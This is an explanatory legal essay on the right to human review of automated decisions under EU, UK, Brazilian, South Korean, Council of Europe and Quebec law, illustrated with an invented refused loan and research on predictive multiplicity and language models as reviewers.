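# Human review of automated decisions: hearing the person, correcting bias and weighing new circumstances

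## Automated decisions and the right to ask for a human review

Human review of automated decisions means that a person reconsiders a decision a computer system has made about someone. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public authorities to set benefits or choose which claims to investigate. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the person affected can often ask the organisation for a human review. Legislators described this right briefly and left most of its details undefined, including how thorough the review has to be.

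France's data protection act of 1978 barred judges from basing a ruling on an automated profile of someone's personality. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 extended a similar protection to other important decisions, and gave letting people put their point of view as one example of a suitable safeguard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018, added a right to have a human intervene.

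### A refused loan

In an invented example with illustrative numbers, someone applies online for a bank loan. The bank's scoring model combines the application with a credit file and estimates a 0.64 probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends only at 0.70 or above, so it sends a refusal within seconds, without any employee having seen the application.

The credit file wrongly shows an unpaid bill of 900 euros. The applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, which the system does not record. The model also underestimates how reliably people with short credit histories repay, and the applicant is one of them. The applicant knows about the job and may find out about the error in the file, but nobody could detect the model's flaw from a single refusal.

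### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't cover a streaming service's automated film recommendations, because they have little effect on people, or a decision by a loan officer who reads a score and then makes up their own mind, because that decision isn't solely automated. The decision to refuse the applicant meets both conditions. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

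In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities treated Article 22(1) as a general ban that binds organisations whether or not anyone objects, even though its wording, a "right not to be subject", sounds like a right that a person has to invoke. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view as the authorities in 2023.

The ban has three exceptions. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data (here, the bank), may decide automatically if

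- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

A bank will usually rely on the contract exception, which requires automation to be "necessary". According to the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. Read strictly, that would rule out automated lending at any bank that could afford enough loan officers. The authorities did not go that far, and gave the example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post as a case that might pass. It is unclear how many loan applications would be enough.

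A controller that relies on contract or consent owes the person something in return. Under Article 22(3) it must take suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests, and these must include at least three things:

- **Human intervention.** The person can have someone acting for the controller review the decision.
- **Expressing a point of view.** The person can put forward facts, arguments and objections, such as the job contract.
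- **Contesting the decision.** The person can dispute the outcome itself.

These depend on one another. A point of view is worth little if no human reads it, and a human who reads it but cannot reopen the outcome is only taking messages. The words "at least" make the list a minimum. (Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision, which Article 22 itself does not mention.)

Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that rest on the second exception, where the law that authorises the automated decision must contain its own safeguards. Someone automatically refused a benefit by a public authority may therefore have different protections from the loan applicant. Article 22(4) sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

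### When a score is itself the decision

In the invented case, the bank does its own scoring. Many lenders instead buy scores from a credit agency, and for years it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to the agency. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating such a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred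 the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have none of the duties to the person that come with automated decisions, and the lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen.

The ruling applies only when a lender draws strongly on the score. Treating it as a minor factor among many is not enough, and the Court gave no figure for where the line falls. If an outside agency had produced the applicant's score of 0.64 and the bank rejected practically everyone below 0.70, the agency would itself have made an automated decision. It would need one of the three exceptions, and if it relied on contract or consent, the applicant could ask it for human intervention.

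### Human involvement and human intervention

The law distinguishes between human involvement and human intervention, which are easy to confuse. Human involvement is a person's part in making the first decision. If it is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Human intervention happens afterwards, when the person affected asks for a review. A human reviewer then makes the second decision, which either changes or confirms the first.

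The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM). According to *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), human involvement is one of the key factors in whether the rules apply, and human intervention is a safeguard when they do.

Suppose a loan officer must sign off each refusal before the bank sends it. If the officer reads the files and sometimes approves a loan despite a low score, the applicant has received a human decision and has no right to human intervention under these rules. If the officer just clicks "confirm", the involvement is not meaningful and the applicant has that right. A bank therefore has a motive to place a human early in the process and to overstate that person's role. The EU authorities warned in their guidelines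 that controllers cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

The ICO says that human intervention after an automated decision must be a review that could change the outcome, carried out by someone with the authority and training to change it. The reviewer should consider both the data the system used and anything the person adds. A bank that spot-checks a sample of its refusals may well catch errors, but the ICO does not count this as human intervention because the person affected must initiate it.

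In practice, applicants use the safeguards together. An applicant who writes that the bill is a mistake, that they have a new job and that somebody should please look at the decision again is expressing a point of view, asking for human intervention and contesting the decision. The controller must act without undue delay and within a month at most. It can take up to two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month.

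### The UK's new articles

That guidance interprets UK rules, which now differ from the EU's. After Brexit, the UK kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026.

Article 22A contains the definitions. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the rules cover a decision with no meaningful human involvement that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The definitions have changed little, except that the statute now includes the word "meaningful".

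The EU's Article 22 bans significant automated decisions unless one of three exceptions applies. Under Article 22B, the UK now bans them only when they use sensitive data, again with exceptions. A British bank that wants to refuse loans automatically therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It can rely on its legitimate interests, a general ground for processing data that requires the bank to weigh its own interests against the person's. The EU's three exceptions do not include this ground.

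Article 22C contains the safeguards, which matter more now that the UK has narrowed the ban on automated decisions. The controller must give people information about the decision and let them make representations (the UK's term for expressing a point of view), obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The UK added the information duty to the EU's list. The safeguards also apply whichever legal ground the controller relies on, so the right to a review is wider than under the EU's Article 22(3), which covers only contract and consent.

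Article 22D lets the government change these rules by regulation, for instance by specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's guidance is still under consultation, and the final version may differ.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law that would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with three exceptions. The new text would instead allow such decisions, but only in those three situations.

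AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission was turning away from the general prohibition and making automated decisions easier. The claim about the prohibition seems overstated, because allowing such decisions "only in these three situations" still forbids them in all others, and the three situations have not changed.

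The second half is right, because the Commission attached a clause to the contract exception under which automation could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The argument that a bank could have used loan officers would no longer work. More refusals like the applicant's would be lawful, and more people would depend on what happens when they ask for a review. The Commission did not change the paragraph that contains the three safeguards.

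The EU's data protection authorities responded on 11 February 2026 with a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They objected strongly to other parts of the package, above all to a narrower definition of personal data. They were milder on Article 22. In the EDPB's announcement, *Digital Omnibus*, they listed it among the changes that need fine-tuning and asked for clarification to make the amendments "meaningful and legally sound".

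Member states went further and began to undo the rewrite. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter from April in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the second compromise text was practically identical to the current law and would do nothing for fully automated decisions. EDRi and the lobbyist, who wants more automation, describe successive drafts in much the same way, so the description is probably fair.

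The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a third compromise text dated 21 May 2026, restores the "right not to be subject" and keeps the present wording of the three safeguards under a new paragraph number. Recital 38 retains part of the Commission's idea. Under it, the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the controller from automating it, and a controller with several equally effective automated options should pick the less intrusive one. A recital guides interpretation and is not itself a rule, but this one bears directly on the word "necessary". If it became law, the comparison would again exclude the bank's loan officers.

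The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in a 179-page text, which Rijo (2026) identifies as document 14756/26 in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The headlines were not about automated decisions, and White's summary in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22. The May draft therefore indicates the Council's direction on automated decisions, but the October wording may differ.

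None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only when Parliament has its own position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the talks had not begun as of 23 November 2026. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, expected Parliament's work to run past the usual target of February. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the 2018 version of Article 22 applies throughout the EU.

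## Why running the system again is not a second decision

The cheapest way for the bank to answer the applicant's letter is to run the application through the scoring model again and send out the result. Article 22(3) doesn't obviously forbid this, because it lets people contest a decision but doesn't specify how the controller must then decide.

### Four ways to decide again

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out four ways a controller could decide a contested case again. Their paper is mainly about explanations, but to say which explanation would help someone contest a decision, they first had to work out what contesting it leads to.

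| Who makes the new decision | What the human does | Does Article 22(3) apply to the new outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| A human, afresh | Decides without any help from the system | No |
| A human, using the system's output | Weighs the output, the person's objections or both | No |
| The system, after a human check | Checks the input data and the processing | Yes |
| The system alone | Nothing | Yes |

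The right-hand column follows from the scope of Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. An applicant can therefore use the article to demand a human decision after a second automated refusal, but not after a refusal by a human. That difference is reasonable if the human decided properly, but if the human barely looked, the applicant loses the right without having had a proper review. Wachter and colleagues describe a case in which an employee passes on the system's new result and the controller treats it as no longer solely automated. The EU authorities' warning about fabricated human involvement is an argument against treating it that way.

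Which of the four options the law requires depends on whether people must invoke the three safeguards (human intervention, expressing a point of view and contesting the decision) together. If they must, the system can't decide again without some human involvement. If they can invoke them separately, someone could contest a refusal without asking for a human, and simply running the system again might be a lawful answer. Wachter and colleagues thought the text left all four options open. They leaned towards separate rights, because a person who doesn't understand a decision may want to talk to a human without challenging the outcome. The European Parliament had proposed an explicit right to "human assessment", but the final text left it out.

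The applicant's letter asks for all three safeguards, so a rerun with no human involved fails on either reading. It's less clear whether the bank may have an employee check the data and then let the model decide. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) held in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* that a review needs meaningful human input of its own, and that without it the applicant can contest the reviewed decision just as they could the original. On that view the bank gains little from a rerun, because the applicant can send the same letter again.

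### What a rerun changes in the loan case

A scoring model is a fixed formula. If the bank runs it again on the same application and credit file, it returns 0.64 again, which confirms only that the software works.

Suppose an employee reads the letter, confirms that the unpaid bill of 900 euros is a mistake and deletes it before the rerun. The score rises to, say, 0.68, still below the cut-off of 0.70, so the result is another refusal, this time based on correct data.

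The job contract can't raise the score because the model has no input where the employee could enter it. The model also still underestimates people with short credit histories, and this bias affects the new score of 0.68 in the same way as it affected the earlier 0.64.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal account of why the bill and the contract are so different. It treats the bill as an incorrect feature value, meaning a wrong entry in a field the model uses. If the model is otherwise sound and correcting the entry would reverse the result, the original decision was wrong by the bank's own standards. A rerun is a good way to check this. Here the correction falls 0.02 short, so the applicant can't win on this ground.

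The contract may be what they call overruling evidence, a fact outside the model's inputs that would reverse the decision if the bank took it into account. They prove that a decision-maker who estimates probabilities perfectly will make no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it, and often fewer. Real estimates aren't perfect and reading letters costs money, so it doesn't follow that a bank must seek out every fact. But given the proof, a bank can't easily cite accuracy as a reason for ignoring the contract.

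### When an equally good model disagrees

The bank could also run the application through a different model. Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as which past loans to train the model on, how complex to make it and which random number to start the training with. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

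Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it for one person with a conflict ratio. They collect a pool of models of similar accuracy, count how many predict each outcome for that person, and divide the smaller count by the size of the pool:

conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

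If 35 out of 100 models would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse, the ratio is 0.35. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

How many people get conflicting predictions depends on the data and the pool of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues measured this on COMPAS, a well-known American dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. With 500 models, about 48% of people received at least one conflicting prediction. With an exhaustive search that found more than two million simple decision trees, the figure was 52%. These figures are high, but a person is counted even if only one model in two million disagrees with the rest, so they don't mean that half of all predictions could as easily have gone the other way.

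*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports much more agreement. Its models used different scoring rules, yet all of them agreed on nearly 70% of cases, and the disagreement was concentrated among people close to the cut-off. The two results are compatible, since the researchers built their pools differently, and a wider pool finds more conflict. (In some of their other experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which is generous.)

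Our applicant's score of 0.64 or 0.68 is close to the cut-off of 0.70, where models tend to disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern near cut-offs and showed that the disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

If the bank tries a second model and it approves the loan, that does not by itself show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more limited result, which assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. Of the 100 models above, the 35 that approve the loan are wrong if the data warrant a refusal, and the 65 that refuse it are wrong if the data warrant an approval. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

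That is a real criticism of how the bank chose its model, but it doesn't mean this refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If the data warrant a refusal, the bank happened to pick one of the 65 models that classify the applicant correctly. A single conflicting output is even weaker evidence of an error, because nobody knows whether a third of comparable models would produce it or only one in a million. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes correctness from multiplicity, which is about whether a prediction "could have been different under an equally valid model".

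Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a decision is right. In the recidivism study, the models agreed partly because they made some of the same errors. Models trained on the same past loans could all underestimate how likely people with short credit histories are to repay, and the contract would be missing from the data they all use.

A conflict is therefore a good reason for a human to look at the case, but if the bank just adopts the second model's answer, it replaces one arbitrary pick with another. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers give conflict ratios to the organisations using their systems. Those organisations could then judge whether the output is reliable enough for the person being assessed.

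### The argument against reruns, step by step

The case against treating a rerun as the review that Article 22(3) promises goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant has a right to express a point of view and to contest the outcome.
2. Those rights are empty unless the new decision can change in response to any relevant point, including one that nobody foresaw.
3. A rerun can respond only to changes in the inputs that the developers chose.
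4. Some relevant points, such as the job contract or the complaint about short credit histories, are not among those inputs.
5. So a rerun can't give the applicant what the right promises.

The first step comes directly from the text, and the fourth is hard to deny for any scoring model. Developers can add a field for job contracts, but the next applicant will have a circumstance that still has no field, such as an inheritance or recovery from an illness.

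The second step is an interpretation, and a bank could object that contesting a decision means pointing out mistakes in it, so once it has deleted the bill it has nothing left to fix. The best reply comes from the older legal principle that a decision-maker must hear the people affected. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, explain that this principle requires the decision-maker both to listen and to be open to persuasion by what they hear. A scoring model that has no input for the applicant's best point isn't open to persuasion on it. I find no comparable principle supporting the bank's reading, although the wording of Article 22(3) alone doesn't settle which reading is right.

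A shorter argument is that the article provides for human intervention, and a rerun involves no human. That is enough for anyone who has asked for a human. But the argument depends on the word "human", which a legislature can delete, and it doesn't explain why the law should require a human.

### A language model as the reviewer

The third step is now out of date for some systems. A large language model can read the applicant's letter, recognize that a permanent contract is relevant to repayment and weigh it against the score, even though no developer created a field for it. If the bank used one to review refusals, the objection that the system can't consider new facts would fail.

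In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. It followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas the judges did the reverse. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'.

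Posner and Saran leave open who judged better. GPT-4o's pattern looks attractive for the loan applicant, since a letter to a bank tends to mix relevant facts with pleas for sympathy, and a reviewer should be able to separate them. But when precedent pointed towards reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction 16 percentage points more often than law students did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, which would be a serious fault in a system that reviews refusals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but tests on many other models largely confirmed the main results.

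Suttle and Lillis looked for a different fault, which is that a language model's decision may depend on who argues the case. They took 15 court cases that had divided the judges, had four language models act as advocates by writing arguments for each side, and asked language models to decide. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if only the merits counted. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

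Some of that is healthy, since a judge should respond to good arguments, but the applicant's chances could also depend on who, or what, wrote the letter. The model that was hardest to sway, a small version of GPT-5, showed no clear preference for either side in about half of the cases, which suggests that it was partly guessing, so a low figure isn't always a good sign. The study used only hard cases, where experts disagree, and a signed job contract is easier to judge. Skilled advocacy can sway human judges too, so the results don't show that a bank employee would do better.

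*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and found that they produced rulings citing non-existent provisions. This result now carries less weight because it provides little evidence about models released since then.

Institutions that have put AI into appeals have so far left the final decision to a human. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that two parties argue entirely through documents. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), both parties must opt in, and they check the system's summary of their submissions before it proceeds. A human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and issues the award. Human reviewers could usefully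 copy the check on summaries, because it lets people see whether the decision-maker has understood them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility.

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. Under the plan described in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google system would read the hearing record and draft the ruling, and the referee would have to sign it. The draft takes five minutes and the human check another 10 to 30, while writing a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The contract requires the system to produce results that state workers agree with nine times out of ten, so a tenth of its drafts could be wrong, and the referee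 would have to find the errors.

In its own account, published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, the state reports "transformational" early results and response times cut by up to 75%. These claims seem premature, since the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals in early 2026. The state also stresses that referees keep full authority over decisions.

Such a decision may be set aside even if a person signed it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports what seems to be the first Canadian ruling to set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI.

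The bank's original plan still fails because the scoring model can't read the letter. A language model that reads it and decides would be a better reviewer than a rerun of the scoring model, and possibly better than a hurried employee. But in the EU its decision would still be solely automated, so the applicant could contest it and ask for a human. The legal preference for a human therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on machines being unable to take account of what an applicant says.

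### Is there a good reason to insist on a human?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks there is no general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers the main reasons for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to treat people as individuals, and harm to society at large. He finds that none of them justifies it. Human decision-makers are often less accurate than machines and have biases of their own, and their reasons can be just as hard to inspect. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system whose designers have also attended to due process, privacy and equality.

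Veale and colleagues point out that if a system outperforms humans, a human who routinely disagrees with it will mostly make things worse. But this assumes that both have the same information. A system that outperforms loan officers across 10,000 ordinary files may still do worse than they would on a file where the applicant has brought a document it can't read.

A model is well calibrated, in the statistical sense, if about 64% of the people it scores at 0.64 repay. A bank that checked this separately for people with short credit histories would find that the model underestimates their chance of repaying and could correct it, so Huq's right would help the applicant there. It wouldn't help with the contract, because a perfectly calibrated model can give 0.64 to people with and without new permanent jobs, even though those with the jobs may be much safer borrowers. Huq could answer that the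 bank should then use a machine that reads contracts. If the only aim is a correct result, that answer is strong and gets stronger as the machines improve.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson predict that arguments from machine error will weaken over time, and look for one that won't. They propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant and has to decide with that in mind, whereas a machine, however accurate, can't change places with anyone it judges.

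Role-reversibility gives a reason for a human decision-maker that better technology can't defeat. It is most convincing for juries, which are Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main case, and it extends fairly naturally to officials who decide on benefits. It is weaker for a bank, because a private lender's decision isn't an act of democratic self-government, even though a loan officer might well need a loan one day. Role-reversibility also sets few requirements for what the human should do. A referee who could lose a job tomorrow satisfies it just by signing Nevada's draft, unless it also requires the referee to make the judgement personally.

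The disagreement is about whether judgement by a fellow human has value apart from its results. Anyone who thinks it doesn't should accept Huq's position wherever the systems are good enough. Experiments like *Judge AI* can't settle the question for those who think it does.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have decisions based solely on automated processing reviewed by a natural person. That December, President Michel Temer dropped the requirement for a human reviewer by deleting the words "by a natural person". He did so through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs Congress's approval to last.

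Congress tried to restore the requirement in a softer form. Its clause, quoted in the veto message (Presidência da República, 2019), required a natural person to carry out the review but left the details to the data protection authority, which could take into account the organisation's size and how much data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause in July 2019 on the advice of the economy and science ministries, the comptroller general and the central bank. According to Mayer Brown's *Alterações na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2019), one reason given was that human review would affect the supply of consumer credit and, through it, inflation and monetary policy. This concern seems overstated, since the clause allowed for exceptions based on size and data volume.

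Congress upheld the veto in October 2019. *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, from the state-owned data-processing company Serpro, explained that another machine could now do the review. Organisations may still offer human review, but a refused borrower in São Paulo can ask for a review without having a statutory right to have a person do it.

The law doesn't say what the review must contain, either. In a technical note, the data protection authority was still collating public comments for a project to regulate the right to review as part of its work on AI (ANPD, 2025). AGU's *Parecer nº 00056/2025* (2025), a government legal opinion, lists the review of automated decisions among the subjects of separate draft rules on people's data rights. Until there is a rule, a bank can argue that a rerun is a review. The borrower can reply, as in the second step of the argument above, that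 repeating a calculation isn't reviewing it, but can't cite the word "human" in support.

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, covers decisions by fully automated systems. If someone validly refuses such a decision, the controller must stop applying it or process the case again with human intervention, unless it has a good reason not to. Rerunning the system without human intervention therefore does not meet the requirement to process the case again.

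The Korean right is also narrower because people can refuse a decision only if it has a major effect on their rights or duties, and can't refuse one based on consent, a statute or the needs of a contract. These three grounds are close to the exceptions in the EU's Article 22. But relying on a contract obliges a bank in the EU to provide human intervention, while in South Korea it removes the applicant's right to refuse, leaving them able to ask only for an explanation or for the bank to consider points they submit. The loan applicant would be best off in the EU or the UK.

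### Fresh review and error review

Even where a human must decide, the reviewer can either work out what the decision should be without deferring to the first result (a fresh review) or check only whether the first decision contained a mistake (an error review).

An error reviewer at the bank would find the wrong bill, delete it and get 0.68, which is still below 0.70, so the refusal would stand. The contract wouldn't change this, because the system was never built to consider it and so made no error by leaving it out. The reviewer could count the underestimate for short credit histories as an error, but can't detect it from a single file. A person would sign the decision, but even a conscientious error review may reach the same result as the corrected rerun.

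A fresh reviewer would start from what the bank now knows. The applicant doesn't owe the 900 euros, has a permanent job and scores 0.68 on a model that ignores the job. The reviewer would treat the score as one piece of evidence in deciding whether the bank should lend. It probably should, though the reviewer would have to decide how much weight a new contract deserves, and might reasonably refuse if the salary turned out to be too low for the repayments. A fresh review can also go against the applicant by bringing up unfavourable facts that the model missed. Reviewing a case afresh is also difficult, because a reviewer who has seen the first score may drift towards it.

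A human who decides without the system is doing a fresh review, and one who only checks the inputs is doing an error review. A human who weighs the score together with the objections could be doing either, depending on how far they defer to the score.

The GDPR uses neither term. The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines tell the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, and the ICO's draft guidance is similar. This instruction goes beyond an error review, because a reviewer looking only for mistakes in the first decision would have no reason to consider a new contract. It doesn't specify how far the reviewer may defer to the score.

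In Nevada, a benefit claimant who loses before the referee can go to court, but the court can't replace the referee's view of the facts with its own, as a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services pointed out in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*. The court's review of the facts is therefore closer to an error review, and the referee is the last person who can look at them afresh. If the referee signs an AI draft that misrepresents the hearing, the claimant may not get another chance to have someone weigh the evidence.

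## Taking the person's point of view into account

The applicant writes in a letter that the unpaid bill is a mistake, that they have a new permanent job, and that a short credit history doesn't make someone a bad risk. A fresh reviewer has to decide how to treat these points, but Article 22(3) only requires the bank to let the applicant express them.

"Being heard" can mean that the applicant gets to speak, that someone with power over the outcome considers what they say, or that they receive an answer that deals with it. An organisation can provide one of these without the others. If a web form sends comments to a mailbox nobody reads, applicants can speak, but nobody considers what they say. A reviewer may think hard about a letter but reply only "refused", leaving the applicant unable to tell that anyone read it. A bank can also reply with a template thanking the applicant for their comments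 without having considered them.

### The right to be heard in administrative law

English courts required public bodies to hear people long before computers made decisions. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a man named Cooper had begun building a house without giving the local board the notice that a statute required, and the board demolished it. The statute allowed the demolition and didn't mention a hearing. The court still ruled against the board, because the board hadn't let Cooper speak first and he might have had an explanation.

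In *M.M.* (2012), a case about an application for international protection in Ireland, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must be able to make their views known before an authority takes a decision against their interests. The authority must then pay "due attention" to what they submit, examine the case carefully and impartially, and give reasons specific enough for them to understand a refusal.

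The principle binds public authorities, so the loan applicant can't invoke it against a private bank. It also requires a hearing before the decision, when nobody has committed to a result, whereas the applicant is heard only after the refusal.

Article 22(3) extends part of this protection to private companies, and lawyers disagree about how much. Claudio Sarra, a legal scholar at the University of Padua, argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) that the right to contest a decision is the strongest of the article's three rights and can include the other two. Sarra points out that this right arises only where the automation was lawful, so contesting must mean more than objecting that a computer made the decision. It must also mean more than asking for a human or voicing a critical opinion, because the article lists those separately. If it only let people complain, without any consequence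 for the controller, it would be a useless "paper right".

Legislators sometimes list overlapping things, so the argument from the wording isn't conclusive. But if Sarra is right, a bank that collects the applicant's comments and replies with a template has at most let the applicant express a view, and hasn't dealt with the challenge.

### Convention 108+ and Quebec

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has its own data protection treaty, Convention 108, and states agreed a modernised version, Convention 108+, in 2018. Article 9(1)(a) of the modernised version gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Such a decision is therefore unlawful under Convention 108+ if the person's views were not considered, whereas the GDPR gives people a right to express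 their views about certain lawful automated decisions.

The explanatory report to the Convention lists what a person should be able to argue:

- that the data are inaccurate,
- that the profile doesn't fit their particular situation, or
- that other factors should affect the result.

In the applicant's letter, the bill is inaccurate data, the complaint about short credit histories is an objection to the profile, and the job contract is another factor. The report says that people whose creditworthiness has been assessed only by software should be able to point out inaccurate data before anyone uses it, which implies a hearing before the decision.

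The Convention is weaker in other respects. The right does not apply where a law authorises the automated decision and provides suitable safeguards, and the explanatory report guides interpretation but is not binding. In early 2025, the modernised treaty still did not have enough ratifications to take effect.

Since September 2023, section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing to tell the person affected. On request, the business must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

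Because the recipient must be able to review the decision, a business can't direct observations to a mailbox nobody reads or to a call-centre employee who can only read the refusal aloud. The right applies however minor the decision, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 doesn't. But section 12.1 doesn't expressly oblige the member of staff to carry out a review or to reply. A business could argue that it has complied once the right person has received the observations. The objection to this argument is that there would be little point in requiring a recipient who can review the decision if that person were free to ignore the observations.

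| Rule | When the person speaks | Must someone consider it? | Must there be an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU right to be heard (public authorities) | Before the decision | Yes | Yes, with specific reasons |
| Convention 108+, Article 9(1)(a) | Before the decision, on the natural reading | Yes | Not stated |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Usually afterwards | Implied | The controller must report what action it took |
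| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Afterwards | Implied, and explicit in the ICO's draft guidance | The controller must report what action it took |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Usually afterwards | Implied | Not stated |

### Why people need reasons before they can object

An applicant who is refused without reasons has to guess what went wrong. They might write two pages about their income, which was never a problem, and not mention a bill that counted against them because they don't know it is in the file.

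The Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found CK's credit standing insufficient. CK wanted to know how it had reached that result. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), which quotes the main holdings, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" and make clear to the person which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every step of the computation isn't enough, because the explanation must be easy to understand.

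The Court linked this explanation to the safeguards in Article 22(3). People need it to express their point of view on the decision and to contest it, so an explanation that doesn't help them do so is inadequate. The Court also suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result.

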